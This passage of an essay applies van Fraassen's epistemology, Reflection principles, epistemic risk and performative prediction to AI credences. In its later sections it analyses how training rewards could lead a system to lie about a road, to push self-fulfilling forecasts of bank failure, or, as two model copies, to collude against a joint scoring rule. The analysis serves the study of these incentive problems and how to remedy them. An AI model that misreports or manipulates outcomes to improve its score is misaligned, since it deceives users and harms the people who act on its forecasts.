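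Coherence is a safer training signal when combined with evidence. Scientist AI, a design from the research organization LawZero, trains a system to predict from data and adds a penalty for inconsistent probabilities among its hidden explanations. As Potash describes it, only the correct Bayesian probabilities minimize the whole objective, so ideal training should eliminate a consistent falsehood that conflicts with the data. The models in Potash's test had no such training, so their results don't show how well it works in practice.

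When people can't judge the answers to a question, easier questions with known answers may be the closest substitute for data. Canavan and colleagues combined these with the search for consistency, which helped in some tests but not reliably. They worry most about uses such as detecting lawbreaking by an AI when no person would notice it. A detector that had learned the wrong concept would still give consistent, confident verdicts, and there would be no known cases to reveal the error.

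## What is a well-balanced body of opinion?

Coherence leaves nearly every question open. In *The False Hopes of Traditional Epistemology*, van Fraassen (2000) accepts this and still holds that rationality requires only coherence. What else makes a body of opinion good depends on what people want their opinions for.

According to van Fraassen's *Laws and Symmetry* (1989), people want their opinions to guide their conduct. A guide has to be reliable, which he measures by calibration, and informative. A forecaster who too often says only that there is some chance of rain doesn't help someone decide whether to carry an umbrella.

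The forecasts must also cohere, and the forecaster must be able to endorse how they will change when new data arrive. "Well-balanced" seems a fair description of a body of opinion that meets these requirements. Van Fraassen gives no formula for how much risk of error to accept in return for information.

### What rationality permits

Van Fraassen holds that a person may rationally believe anything that reason doesn't compel them to disbelieve. This is the core of his voluntarism, and it is what he means by "rationality is only bridled irrationality". He calls this the English view of rationality and prefers it to the Prussian view, on which a person may believe only what reason compels them to believe. The contrast comes from the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who described a Prussian idea of law, under which people may do only what the law explicitly permits, and an English idea,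 under which they may do anything it doesn't explicitly forbid.

Permissivists allow people to start with different opinions. Van Fraassen also allows them some choice in how they later revise those opinions. Someone may embrace a new theory even if their earlier opinions and the new evidence together don't require it, as many people did with Darwin's and Einstein's theories.

Voluntarism also holds that people who state an opinion are first of all taking a stand, though they may be reporting a fact about themselves too. Van Fraassen compares this to promising. Someone who says "I promise to give you a horse" and never delivers it can't excuse themselves by saying they only made a false report about whether they were promising. He thinks "It seems likely to me that it will rain" works in a similar way. In another of his examples, a man proposes marriage, and the woman replies that she fully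 intends to marry him and that statistically, such intentions lead to marriage in 78% of cases. Both statements may be true, but he has reason to worry, because she is treating her intention as evidence about what she will do.

### Piero's two forecasts

Van Fraassen uses a weather forecaster called Piero to explain what it takes to stand behind one's future opinions. Piero uses 48 hours of data to prepare a forecast for the six o'clock news. Overnight he receives more data, and he revises the forecast for eight the next morning. He has written down his procedures, as far as he can, in a training manual.

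One evening, Piero announces a 50% chance of rain. Someone works through his manual and finds that the morning forecast will be below 20% whatever data arrive overnight. This is a defect, and it can be seen before the weather is known. If the same thing happens on 100 evenings, the evening and morning forecasts cannot both be calibrated, because the evening ones require rain on 50 of the following days and the morning ones require it on fewer than 20. Listeners who must make plans in the evening also rely on the evening forecast as the best available estimate of the morning one, and according to Piero's own manual it is too high for that purpose.

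Van Fraassen's General Reflection Principle rules this out. It requires a person's current opinion about an event to lie within the range of opinions they think they may have about it at a given later time. Piero's 50% is outside his range of 0 to 20%. The principle is quite weak, since Piero would have satisfied it if just one possible set of overnight data had led to a forecast of 60%.

A similar requirement applies to people who don't use probabilities. Piero's father, Pierone, simply believes that the winter will be either wet, snowy, or dry and freezing. Suppose his rules for changing his mind guarantee that by January he will have ruled out a dry, freezing winter, whatever he observes. If the winter does turn out dry and freezing, he is certain to have replaced a true belief with a false one. If he thinks such a winter is impossible, he should have left it off the list from the start.

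Piero's son, Pierino, shows how someone can lose by trading on opinions like these. He now values one block at three marbles, and he knows that in a year he will value one marble at three blocks. So he will sell three marbles for one block today and buy them back for nine blocks next year, losing eight blocks. A bookmaker can trade bets with someone who violates Reflection and exploit them in the same way. But van Fraassen now rests his case on Piero's professional integrity, which he thinks is reason enough to correct the manual even if no one bets against Piero.

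### From the range to an exact rule

For a person with exact credences, the general principle leads to a more precise one. Let A be a claim and X the event that the person's later credence in A is x. Consider a bet on A at a price of x, which is called off unless X happens. If X happens, the person gains 1 − x if A is true and loses x if A is false.

When the later time comes, this bet will have an expected value of 0 for the person. If their credence in A is not x, the bet is off. If it is x, the expected value is x(1 − x) − (1 − x)x = 0. The person knows this in advance. Van Fraassen applies the General Reflection Principle to expected values as well as to credences, so the bet must also have an expected value of 0 now:

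(1 − x) P(A and X) − x P(not-A and X) = 0.

Adding x P(A and X) + x P(not-A and X), which equals x P(X), to both sides gives P(A and X) = x P(X). Dividing by P(X), provided it isn't 0, gives

P(A | my later credence in A is x) = x.

This is the Special Reflection Principle, the form in which van Fraassen first stated Reflection in 1984. It assumes the person will know their own later credences. If they are sure to have some exact credence in A later, the principle implies that their present credence is the average of the possible later ones, weighted by how likely each is.

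The commuter from the opening table satisfies this principle by planning to conditionalize. If they see snow, with a probability of 0.20, their credence in a late train will be 0.75. If they don't, it will be 0.10 / 0.80 = 0.125. The weighted average is 0.20 × 0.75 + 0.80 × 0.125 = 0.25, which is their present credence. The same holds for anyone who plans to conditionalize on whichever of several mutually exclusive pieces of evidence they receive. An argument against Reflection is therefore also an argument against requiring people to conditionalize. Van Fraassen finds it remarkable that critics of Reflection hadn't raised their objections against conditionalization much earlier.

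Reflection doesn't require great confidence in one's later judgement. Someone may suspect they will be overconfident, as long as they think they are just as likely to err by the same proportion in the other direction. They can't expect to err in a particular direction without changing their present opinion.

### Why a rule must be conditionalization

Reflection doesn't require anyone to follow a rule, but van Fraassen argues that people who do follow one should conditionalize. In his example, a die from an alien planet has one of ten biases, which give an ace a chance of 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%. Peter considers them equally likely. If the first four tosses are aces, conditionalization would give him a credence of about 0.87 in a fifth. But a travelling preacher persuades him to give extra credence to hypotheses that explain the evidence well, so after four aces his credence will be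 0.90.

Before the first toss, a friend sells Peter three bets at prices he considers fair:

| The bet pays | if | Price |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | the first four tosses are aces and the fifth is not | $325.05 |
| $1,300 | the first four tosses are not all aces | $970.67 |
| $300 | the first four tosses are all aces | $76.00 |

Peter pays $1,371.72 in all. If the first four tosses are not all aces, he collects $1,300. If they are, he collects $300 and still owns the $10,000 bet, which now pays if the fifth toss is not an ace. His credence in that is 0.10, so he sells the bet back to his friend for $1,000. Either way, he gets back $1,300 and loses $71.72. If he had conditionalized, he would have asked for about $1,283 and made a profit after four aces.

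Peter also violates the Special Reflection Principle, because his present credence in a fifth ace is only 0.87 conditional on his later credence in it being 0.90.

The friend's scheme depends on knowing what Peter will think after four aces. The friend can't plan such a scheme against someone who hasn't adopted a rule and intends to make up their mind when the evidence comes in. Van Fraassen doesn't consider such a person irrational. He thinks conditionalization is the normal way to absorb evidence, but that people may interrupt it to adopt a new theory.

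### Ulysses, the drug and the forgotten croissant

Ulysses knows that steering towards the Sirens would wreck his ship. He also expects that, once he hears them sing, he will be convinced that steering towards them would bring peace and happiness, so he has himself tied to the mast. His present opinion is outside the range of opinions he foresees holding, so he violates Reflection. Yet he seems perfectly rational.

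David Christensen calls obeying the Special Reflection Principle in some cases "downright stupid". In his example, a psychedelic drug makes people confident they can fly. Someone who learns that they have just swallowed it may expect that in an hour their credence that they can fly will be 0.99. The principle requires their present credence that they can fly, given that they will have that later credence, to be 0.99 too.

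William Talbot's example involves only ordinary forgetting. A person who has just eaten a croissant for breakfast is certain of it. They also know that a year from now they will have forgotten that day and will think it unlikely that they had a croissant.

Richard Jeffrey suggested restricting Reflection to changes of mind that the person considers reasonable. Van Fraassen prefers to defend the principle as it stands. His defence from disability starts with the case of death. Reflection doesn't apply to a time when a person will have no opinions, and he thinks the same is true if a drug or a song takes away the ability to form them. Someone who talks in their sleep or repeats what a torturer dictates isn't expressing an opinion. If the Sirens' song makes Ulysses act on impulses that he himself considers irrational, his behaviour then isn't evidence of what he thinks.

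The defence from integrity covers people who will keep control of their opinions. Van Fraassen says that if the keeper of a department's cookie fund is asked whether they will steal from it, they should say no, rather than offer a forecast based on the usual rate of theft. He then imagines a scientist who rejects materialism, but whose team discovers that a dietary deficiency causes people to believe it. The scientist learns that their own diet will have this deficiency for the next five years. They should resolve to change their mind only for good reasons, rather than predict their own conversion. People can keep this control even without much deliberation. For example, people who predict rain when their chilblains hurt will start waiting for stronger pain if the chilblains get worse.

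Every proposed counterexample therefore falls into one of two cases. Either the person will be able to manage their opinions, and should commit themselves to doing it well, or they won't, and what they say will not express an opinion. This argument works for Ulysses and for the drug if the effects are severe enough. It works less well for Patrick Maher's example of a person who expects to be overconfident about their driving after ten drinks. Van Fraassen replies that nobody is certain how drink will affect them. That may save the general principle in its simplest use, since some of the person's possible later credences in a safe drive will be low. But the special form still requires a present credence of 0.99 in a safe drive on the supposition that their later credence will be 0.99, however unlikely that is. Van Fraassen would then have to say that the drinker's confidence isn't an opinion,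 which is hard to accept when the drinker acts on it by driving.

Jeffrey's restriction deals with this case more directly and weakens the principle only slightly. Piero considers his overnight procedures reasonable, so his evening forecast still violates the restricted principle.

Van Fraassen answers Talbot differently. He thinks that a year from now, the person should have a definite opinion about how often they used to eat croissants, but none about whether they ate one on that particular day. He represents vague opinions by ranges, so someone who thinks rain is two to three times as likely as not has a credence range of 2/3 to 3/4. Having no opinion corresponds to the whole range from 0 to 1, which includes the person's present certainty, so Reflection is satisfied. This seems to throw away useful information. Someone who remembers eating croissants about one day in ten has a good reason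 for a credence of about 0.1 in having eaten one on any given day, and would be sensible to bet accordingly.

A person can violate Reflection without breaking any axiom of probability. Van Fraassen still calls the violation incoherent, because he thinks it is like saying "It will rain, and I do not believe that it will rain." That sentence may well be true, but nobody can sincerely take the stand it expresses. He adds that people aren't always obliged to be rational, and he forgives violations of Reflection as readily as other lapses.

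### Does anything go?

If coherence is the only requirement for rationality, many strange opinions are rational. For example, someone who has seen 800 successes in 1,000 trials can coherently assign a credence of 0.1 to success on the next trial.

Van Fraassen replies that people never choose from the full range of coherent opinions. They already hold many opinions when they meet new evidence, and only a few changes to those opinions are live options for them. For example, a physicist can't now simply decide to believe in cold fusion, because nobody has managed to fit it into a hypothesis that agrees with both the rest of physics and the laboratory results. This is so even though cold fusion is imaginable and he knows of no proof that it is impossible.

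People can also criticize an opinion without calling it irrational. In an example from van Fraassen's *Laws and Symmetry*, a man named Peter says he saw a flying saucer yesterday and therefore now believes in reincarnation. Van Fraassen would ask whether Peter was courageous, reckless or foolish, as one might ask about someone who built a house or joined a revolution.

Psillos (2007) argues in *Putting a Bridle on Irrationality* that this conception of rationality is too thin, and that a belief's content also affects whether it is rational. The example of the 1,000 trials supports him. Van Fraassen can explain why few people would end up with a credence of 0.1, and he can call that credence foolish, but he can't call it irrational, which many would say a theory of rationality ought to do.

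Kvanvig, in *A critique of van Fraassen's voluntaristic epistemology*, rejects both halves of the position. He argues that the case against rules other than conditionalization is unsound. He also argues that voluntarism faces a fatal dilemma because reasoning is non-monotonic, which means that an added premise can undo a conclusion. Someone who sees open umbrellas may conclude that it is raining, then withdraw that conclusion on learning that a film crew is filming in the street. It seems they should withdraw it, and conditionalization can explain why if they already thought rain unlikely given umbrellas and a film crew. Voluntarism has more trouble explaining why, because it doesn't require anyone to conditionalize.

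Chakravartty (2004) argues in *Stance relativism* that voluntarism leads to a form of relativism, despite van Fraassen's denials. Van Fraassen's answer to the charge of relativism, in *Laws and Symmetry*, draws on the comparison between opinions and commitments. People committed to ending racism or poverty know that they might have had other commitments if their history had been different. They can think those other commitments wrong without thinking them irrational, and knowing that they might have held them is no reason to give up their own. This answers the suggestion that voluntarists must treat all opinions as equally good, but it doesn't give them a way to show someone with a different starting point which opinion is better.

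Park (2018) objects that, on the permissive view, if van Fraassen may rationally disbelieve his colleagues' theories, they may rationally disbelieve his. Van Fraassen could accept this consequence, since he already grants that philosophers who believe in laws of nature, which he rejects, need not be irrational. He could then only try to persuade his opponents, and couldn't call them irrational for disagreeing with him.

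### "Let's not design Carnap's robot"

Carnap treated the choice of a credence function as the design of a robot that learns from experience. Van Fraassen objects to this project's claims to be universal and self-justifying. Diagonal arguments like Putnam's show that no computable method will succeed in every case where some method could. Van Fraassen also argues that science can't certify a particular method as reliable even in the actual world, because scientific laws describe how given conditions develop but don't settle what those conditions are or how probable they were to begin with. Whether a pattern in the data will continue may depend on facts about very small or very distant things that the data don't include.

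He attributes much of the success of simple extrapolation to luck. People live in a fairly stable environment, so forecasting that tomorrow's weather will be like today's does reasonably well. In 1974, British forecasts three days ahead had only 20% less error than this rule, although by 1984 they had 52% less. He also points out that racial stereotyping is an inductive method, because it generalizes from the people someone has met.

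Van Fraassen replaces the robot with a person who has no guarantee of success and relies on luck, courage and technique. By technique he ultimately means logic and mathematics. He illustrates its power with Thomas Pynchon's novel *Gravity's Rainbow*, in which the statistician Roger Mexico studies the V-weapons falling on London in 1944. Mexico divides the city into 576 squares and assumes that the missiles fall at a constant average rate, without clustering. For about 540 missiles, the Poisson formula gives each square a 37% chance of exactly one hit and a 17% chance of exactly two. The counts fit the formula better every day, but they don't help anyone find a safer square, because Mexico assumes that no square is safer than another. The city can still use this knowledge to keep its fire engines and ambulances ready to go anywhere.

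This is a good argument against a machine that could learn anything and prove that its methods work. It does not rule out machines that do well in the world as it happens to be, and van Fraassen himself says people can already design pretty good robots.

### Applying the view to an AI

Van Fraassen writes about people, so applying his view to AI systems extends it. The extended view would require calibration, informativeness and coherence, and developers would also have to examine how a model's credences change and endorse what they find.

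Developers are in a good position to do this because, although Piero's manual is incomplete, they can run a model on the same question many times and record where its credence ends up. Suppose a model starts with a credence of 0.9 in an answer, and in every run its credence falls to 0.3 after a user objects three times without giving a reason. The objections are some evidence against the answer, and the model may judge beforehand that the answer would still have a 0.6 chance of being right after three of them. The Special Reflection Principle says this judgement should match the model's later credence of 0.3. Since it doesn't, the model either gives the objections too little weight now or will give them too much later.

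Van Fraassen's two defences help to sort such cases. If a user asks a model to play a character who thinks the earth is flat, the replies aren't the model's opinions, and Reflection doesn't apply to them. This exemption doesn't cover a model that gives way to pressure while answering in its own voice, because the user will take the answer as its opinion. Under the defence from integrity, such a model should commit to changing its credences only for good reasons, though a language model's stated commitment means little until tests show that the model keeps it.

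His answer to the "anything goes" objection is weaker for AI than for people. The answer relies on people sharing a stock of earlier opinions, which leaves few views they could seriously accept. A model trained on human writing has much of that stock, but training can also give it opinions that no person would reach, and those opinions may be perfectly coherent.

### Do models' credences drift predictably?

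A model's credence may change as it reasons, even without new evidence, because working through a problem can reveal things the model had overlooked. Reflection allows this as long as the credence doesn't move in a predictable direction on average. Suppose a model starts at 60%, and half of its lines of reasoning end at 40% and half at 80%, so the average is still 60%. If they end at 75% on average, the model should have started there or should reason differently. Statisticians call a quantity a martingale if its expected later value always equals its present value.

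Zhonghao He, Tianyi Qiu and colleagues (2025) turned this into a test in *Martingale Score*. They compared models' credences before and after reasoning across many questions, and measured how well the first credence predicted the change. In its simplest form, the test fits a line,

later credence − first credence = β × first credence + constant.

If changes are unpredictable, the slope β is 0. A positive slope means that high credences tend to rise relative to low ones. With a slope of 0.1 and a constant of −0.05, for example, a credence that starts at 0.8 ends at 0.83 on average and one that starts at 0.2 ends at 0.17, so the model's reasoning tends to reinforce its initial opinion.

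The team used forecasting questions, questions about values and reviews of academic papers. They found violations across models and ways of prompting, typically with a positive slope, which they call belief entrenchment. Random noise in the first answers is unlikely to be the cause, because an answer that is too high by chance would tend to be followed by a lower one, which pushes the slope down.

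The test needs no answer key, so developers can use it on questions that nobody can yet grade. Where answers were available, the score also predicted accuracy. But a positive slope has the same ambiguity as Piero's two forecasts. The reasoning may be making the model overconfident, or it may be correcting first credences that were too cautious. Only outcomes can distinguish these explanations. A slope of 0 doesn't prove good reasoning either, since a model that never revises its credences would also have a slope of 0.

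Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested for drift in a different way in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* Suppose a model has seen some tosses of a coin and gives heads a probability of 0.7 on the next one. It then generates 50 more tosses itself and predicts the toss after those. Over many repetitions, its probability for heads should still average 0.7, because the tosses it made up contain no information about the coin. They found violations of this requirement in language models, and that the models' uncertainty didn't shrink with more data as a Bayesian's would. Both studies used models that are now old, so they are better evidence that drift can be measured than of how much current models drift.

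## Where do these goals conflict?

Two goals conflict only if getting more of one means accepting less of the other. System B was more accurate than System A but worse calibrated, yet accuracy and calibration didn't conflict, because anyone who knew System B's record could correct its numbers and get both. Three other pairs of goals are harder to reconcile: gaining truth and avoiding error, following the evidence and being accurate, and forecasting the world accurately and not influencing it.

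### Gaining truth and avoiding error

In *The Will to Believe* (1896), William James held that two commandments, "Believe truth!" and "Shun error!", govern what people believe. Lipton explains in *Epistemic Options* that someone who cared only about avoiding falsehoods would believe nothing, while someone who cared only about truths would believe as much as possible. People care about both, and they can't learn from observation how to balance the two. James used this point against Clifford to defend religious beliefs that the evidence doesn't compel. It is also a source of van Fraassen's voluntarism.

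For full beliefs, the balance between gaining truths and avoiding errors determines how probable a claim must be before it is worth believing. In a 2015 blog post, *Jamesian epistemology formalised*, Pettigrew assigns a value of R to a true belief, −W to a false one and 0 to suspended judgement. Believing a claim then has a higher expected value than suspending judgement only if the claim's probability is above W/(R + W). If W is twice R, this threshold is 2/3. Error penalties in tests of language models create the same kind of threshold.

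To rule out believing contradictions, the penalty for a false belief (W) has to be greater than the reward for a true one (R). If R is greater than W, a person who believes both that it will rain and that it won't gains R − W whatever the weather, which is more than they would get by suspending judgement.

Credences are less sensitive to the balance. Under any strictly proper score, someone with a credence of 0.7 expects to do best by keeping it, however the score weighs different errors. But attitudes to error can still affect which score a person uses. Babic, in *A Theory of Epistemic Risk*, starts from the credence that gets the same penalty whether the claim is true or false. Under the Brier score this is 0.5, which costs 0.25 either way. Moving to 0.8 offers a chance of a penalty of only 0.04, but risks one of 0.64. Babic measures the risk of a credence by the area between the two penalty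 curves, from the risk-free credence to the one in question. For the Brier score this is

risk = (p − 0.5)².

A person with credence p expects a penalty of p(1 − p), and this expected penalty and the risk always add up to 0.25. At a credence of 0.8, for example, the expected penalty is 0.16 and the risk is 0.09. Babic proves that a similar relation holds very generally, and that each way of measuring risk corresponds to exactly one scoring rule.

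In one of Babic's examples, the score penalizes errors about true and false claims differently, and the risk-free credence is 0.42. One strictly proper score with this feature gives a credence q a penalty of (1 − q)³ if the claim is true and 1.5q² − q³ if it is false. The penalty for a credence of 0.5 is then 0.125 if the claim is true and 0.25 if it is false, whereas the penalty for 0.42 is about 0.19 either way. Starting from even credences therefore minimizes risk only for someone who treats the two kinds of error alike, and treating them alike is a value judgement.

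Pettigrew (2021), in *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality*, argues that different attitudes to risk can make different credences rational on the same evidence. Before any evidence comes in, a person has no probabilities with which to calculate an expected penalty. Pettigrew therefore has them choose their first credences by weighing the best and worst cases. Suppose someone gives the best case a weight of λ and the worst case a weight of 1 − λ. For a credence q of at least 0.5 in a single claim, the weighted Brier penalty is

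λ(1 − q)² + (1 − λ)q².

A cautious person, with λ at or below 0.5, minimizes this at q = 0.5. A bolder person with λ = 0.7 minimizes it at 0.7 and, by symmetry, equally well at 0.3. Pettigrew then wants everyone to conditionalize. If they all receive evidence that is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, credences of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 become about 0.56, 0.75 and 0.88.

Pettigrew once argued that a person without evidence must divide their credence equally between a claim and its negation, but now rejects that argument. Carnap would have objected that someone with no information either way has no reason to start at 0.7 rather than 0.3. The disagreement matters most when evidence is scarce. If people started at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, then saw evidence a thousand times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, they would all end up above 0.997.

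So the goals of believing truths and avoiding errors conflict for full beliefs, for decisions about whether to answer, and perhaps for starting credences. But that conflict is no reason to raise or lower a credence that someone has already worked out from their evidence.

### Who should set the balance?

An AI system takes epistemic risks on behalf of its users, whereas a person who takes them bears most of the consequences personally. *Questions*, a list of open problems about values in AI, leaves open whether designers should aim mainly to avoid high credences in falsehoods or to reach high credences in truths, and what should guide their choice of thresholds.

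A system needs to keep its credences separate from its thresholds for giving an answer. Suppose it has a credence of 0.8 that a restaurant is open and a credence of 0.8 that two medicines are safe to take together. A user looking for dinner loses little if the first answer is wrong, so a threshold of 0.5 may be right. A threshold of 0.99 would be more sensible for the medicines. Changing the credences to fit the stakes would make them useless for other decisions. The threshold should instead reflect how harmful an error would be in the task at hand, which the user often knows best. The developer has to supply a default estimate of that harm for users who don't say.

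The user's preference shouldn't be decisive when the harm would fall on someone else. In Clifford's example, a shipowner was willing to take a risk with his ship, and his passengers drowned. A builder who asks a chatbot for a quick, confident figure for the load on a balcony similarly puts other people at risk.

Developers also influence a model's starting credences through its training, and those credences can affect everyone who uses the model. Lipton draws on Thomas Kuhn's account of scientific revolutions, in which some scientists defend an old theory while others take a chance on a new one. Their different attitudes to risk let the scientific community hedge its bets. If they all relied on one model, the community would lose that hedge, and a bad starting credence would mislead them all in the same direction. This is a reason for developers to be cautious about bold starting credences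 and for people to use several independently trained models.

### Following the evidence and being accurate

Following the evidence is normally the best way to form accurate beliefs, but Hilary Greaves's *Epistemic Decision Theory* (2013) describes an exception. Emily is walking in a garden, and a child is playing on the grass in front of her. Ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind. If her credence that there is a child in front of her is x, each of the ten has a 1 − x/2 chance of coming out to play.

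Konek and Levinstein, in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, calculate how accurate Emily can expect to be if she matches her other ten credences to the chances:

| Credence in the child she sees | Chance that each of the others comes out | Squared error about the child | Expected error about the other ten | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.875 | 2.125 |
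| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Emily is most accurate if she denies the existence of a child she can plainly see. Changing the scoring rule doesn't remove the problem. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty for a credence of 0 in a truth, but Emily's expected total penalty is still lower with a credence of 0.06 that the child is there (about 4.2) than if she believes her eyes (6.9). Konek and Levinstein note that for any measure of accuracy, someone could construct a case in which going against the evidence in this way improves expected accuracy.

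A machine could face a similar choice without any mind-reading. Suppose a navigation service knows that the main road is blocked. If it reports this, drivers spread out over ten side streets, and each street has an even chance of staying clear. If it reports that the main road is open, everyone drives there and gets stuck, and all ten side streets stay clear. Across the service's reports on all eleven roads, telling the truth gives an expected total squared error of 2.5, while lying gives a total of 1.

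Berker (2013), in *Epistemic Teleology and the Separateness of Propositions*, thinks that such trades reveal a basic mistake in theories that derive what people should believe from the value of true belief. In one of his examples, an atheist scientist can get a grant only from a religious organization that funds believers. The scientist is a bad liar, so getting the money would require sincere belief in God, but the research would then replace many false beliefs with true ones. Berker thinks this obviously doesn't justify the belief. Critics of utilitarianism complain that it ignores the separateness of persons when it sacrifices one person to benefit others. Berker argues that these theories likewise ignore the separateness of propositions, and that with beliefs the trade is never acceptable.

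A defender could reply that only the accuracy of a person's present beliefs counts, or that a belief's later effects don't. Berker finds both restrictions poorly motivated. He adds that people spend time deliberating to reach the right belief eventually, which would make little sense if only present accuracy mattered. He also describes a case in which the gain and loss in accuracy happen at the same time. Someone finds three statements equally plausible and learns that exactly one is false. Unable to work out which, they go back to believing all three. They gain two true beliefs and one false one, but they should have suspended judgement.

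This last case is much less of a problem for a theory of credences. Someone who is certain of all three statements has a total squared error of 1. Someone who gives each a credence of 2/3 has a total of 0.67, whichever statement is false. The cautious response therefore gets a better Brier score without any special rule against trading. The cases of Emily and the scientist remain a problem, because their beliefs affect which other beliefs will be accurate.

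Carr, in *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief*, finds the same problem in a case with only one claim. A perfectly reliable yoga teacher tells a student that their chance of managing a handstand will equal their credence that they will manage it. If the student is certain of either success or failure, they will be right, and their error will be 0. A credence of 0.5 has an expected error of 0.25. But the teacher's information gives the student no more reason to expect success than failure, and Carr thinks that a credence of 0.5 is a perfectly reasonable response.

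The standard arguments from accuracy would support the 0.5, but Carr objects to how they calculate expected accuracy. They use the student's present credences to evaluate every alternative. From a credence of 0.5, certainty of success then has an expected error of 0.5, because the student considers failure as likely as success. But if the student became certain, they would succeed and the error would be 0. The usual calculation includes a situation that can't occur, in which the student is certain of success and fails.

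Carr concludes that philosophers who derive rules of rationality from accuracy face a dilemma. They can count the effects of having a credence, but then maximizing accuracy will sometimes mean violating conditionalization and even coherence. Suppose the handstand will succeed if and only if the student's credence in success is at most 0.5. Credences of 0.5 in success and 0 in failure are incoherent, but their total squared error is 0.25, while no coherent pair can do better than 0.50. Michael Caie, who discusses such cases, accepts that incoherent credences are sometimes rational. If philosophers instead ignore the effects, as Carr chooses to, they can keep the rules but can't justify them simply by saying that following them brings people closer to the truth.

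Konek and Levinstein reply that these cases involve a confusion between evaluating a state of opinion and evaluating the act of adopting it. In an example they borrow from Elizabeth Anscombe, a man shops from a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If the man buys margarine when his list says butter, the mistake is in what he did. If the detective writes "butter" when the man bought margarine, the mistake is in the record. Actions are good if they change the world to fit what someone wants, whereas opinions are good if they fit the world.

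If Emily cared only about accuracy, her best act would be to deny that the first child is there. But she would still know that the child was there and that the other ten were certain to come out, so she should judge a credence of 1 in all eleven children to be more accurate than her own credences. She couldn't keep that advantage by switching, because a credence of 1 in the first child would lower each of the others' chances of coming out to one half. Konek and Levinstein still count her as irrational, because she should judge another state of opinion more accurate than her own. She avoids this only if she believes that the first child is there and gives each of the others a credence of 0.5.

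So a rational person may knowingly pass up some accuracy. Konek and Levinstein compare this to choosing a birthday present. Someone could guarantee that their partner wants the present by buying socks and slipping the partner a pill that makes them want socks. A good giver finds out what the partner already wants, even if that is less certain to succeed.

The reply explains what is wrong with Emily's denial while keeping accuracy as the standard for a state of opinion. But it also confirms that trying to bring about accuracy can conflict with following the evidence. Reinforcement learning rewards the act rather than the state of opinion. If the developers of the navigation service trained it on its total squared error over live traffic, they would reward it for lying about the main road.

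### Forecasting the world and leaving it alone

Economists and computer scientists call a forecast performative if publishing it affects what happens. Suppose many depositors follow an AI system's forecasts of whether a bank will fail. If the system publishes nothing or gives a 0% chance of failure, the bank has a 25% chance of failing. Higher forecasts lead more people to withdraw their money, so that after a forecast of q the chance of failure is

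f(q) = 0.25 + 0.6q.

| Forecast of failure | Chance of failure after the forecast | Expected Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25% | 0.250 |
| 50% | 55% | 0.250 |
| 62.5% | 62.5% | 0.234 |
| 100% | 85% | 0.150 |

Only the forecast of 62.5% is honest, in the sense that the system can still agree with it after publishing it. But the system gets its best expected score by announcing that the bank is certain to fail. That announcement overstates the danger and also creates most of it. The reward gives the system an incentive to make the announcement even if it doesn't want the bank to fail.

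The Brier score is strictly proper, but strict propriety assumes that the forecast doesn't change the probability. Without that assumption, the expected penalty is

f(q)(1 − q)² + (1 − f(q))q².

At an honest forecast, where q = f(q), the slope of this expression is f′(q)(1 − 2q), and f′(q) measures how strongly the forecast affects the chance. The slope is 0 only if a small change in the forecast has no effect on the chance or the honest forecast is exactly 50%. Otherwise the system can improve its expected score by moving away from honesty. For the bank, the slope at 62.5% is −0.15, so a higher forecast scores better. The logarithmic score has the same problem. It penalizes false certainty heavily enough to deter it, but the forecast with the best expected score is still about 91%, which leads to an 80% chance of failure.

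In *Incentivizing Honest Performative Predictions with Proper Scoring Rules* (2023), Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues proved that when forecasts can affect the events they predict, the forecasts with the best expected score generally aren't honest. They also set limits on how far off these forecasts can be. For yes-or-no questions, if there is a limit to how strongly forecasts affect events, a suitable scoring rule can bring the best-scoring forecast as close to an honest one as desired. With three or more possible outcomes, no scoring rule can guarantee this.

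Even for yes-or-no questions, the suitable scoring rules are extreme. One way to build one is to make the penalty for a small misreport proportional to e^(Kq), where q is the forecast. With K = 60, the best forecast for the bank is 65%, and the chance of failure is then 64%. But the penalty for the same small misreport is about 10²⁶ times as large near 100% as near 0%, so the rule would barely penalize errors about unlikely events.

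Another remedy is to stop rewarding the system for its influence. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) distinguishes forecasts that perform best overall from stable forecasts, which are best given the outcomes they produce. Developers can look for a stable forecast by publishing a forecast, observing how often the event happens, using that frequency as the next forecast, and repeating the process. For banks like this one, the forecasts would start at 0%, rise to 25%, 40%, 49% and 54.4%, and approach 62.5%.

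Repeatedly adjusting a credence to match the chance it produces works only if the credence's influence on the outcome is weak enough. Konek and Levinstein discuss an employee, Alice, whose insecure boss is more likely to promote her if she lacks confidence. If her credence that she will be promoted is x, her chance of promotion is 1 − x. A credence of 0.5 is both honest and the most accurate she can have. But if she starts at 0.2 and keeps adopting the latest chance as her credence, she will alternate between 0.2 and 0.8 forever.

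In a harsher version, the boss is certain to promote Alice if her credence is below one half and certain not to otherwise. No credence is then honest. Konek and Levinstein accept that Alice can't be rational here, and blame the situation rather than their theory. Such cases can't arise if the chance f(q) of a yes-or-no event changes continuously with the forecast q. The difference f(q) − q can't be negative at q = 0 or positive at q = 1, so it must be 0 somewhere, and the forecast at that point is honest. Herbert Simon made a similar argument about published election forecasts in 1954.

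Developers could also grade only forecasts that nobody sees. Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed this in *Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017). A random process sometimes hides the system's answer, and the system earns its reward only then. The bank forecaster would do best by predicting the bank's chance of failure when no forecast is published, which is 25%, so it would have no reason to start a panic. But publishing that forecast raises the chance to 40%, so a depositor who relies on it would underestimate the risk.

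Having AI systems compete can remove their incentive to manipulate events, without hiding their forecasts. Suppose two systems forecast the bank's failure, the public acts on the average of their forecasts, and each system's reward is its rival's Brier penalty minus its own. Making the bank's fate more predictable now lowers both penalties equally, so it raises neither system's reward. If one system forecasts 62.5%, the other can only lose by forecasting anything else. Rubi Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) develops this approach for systems that predict the results of a decision-maker's options, where a single system could gain by steering the decision-maker towards the most predictable option. The method depends on the systems competing, and two copies of the same model might learn to coordinate instead, for example by taking turns to win.

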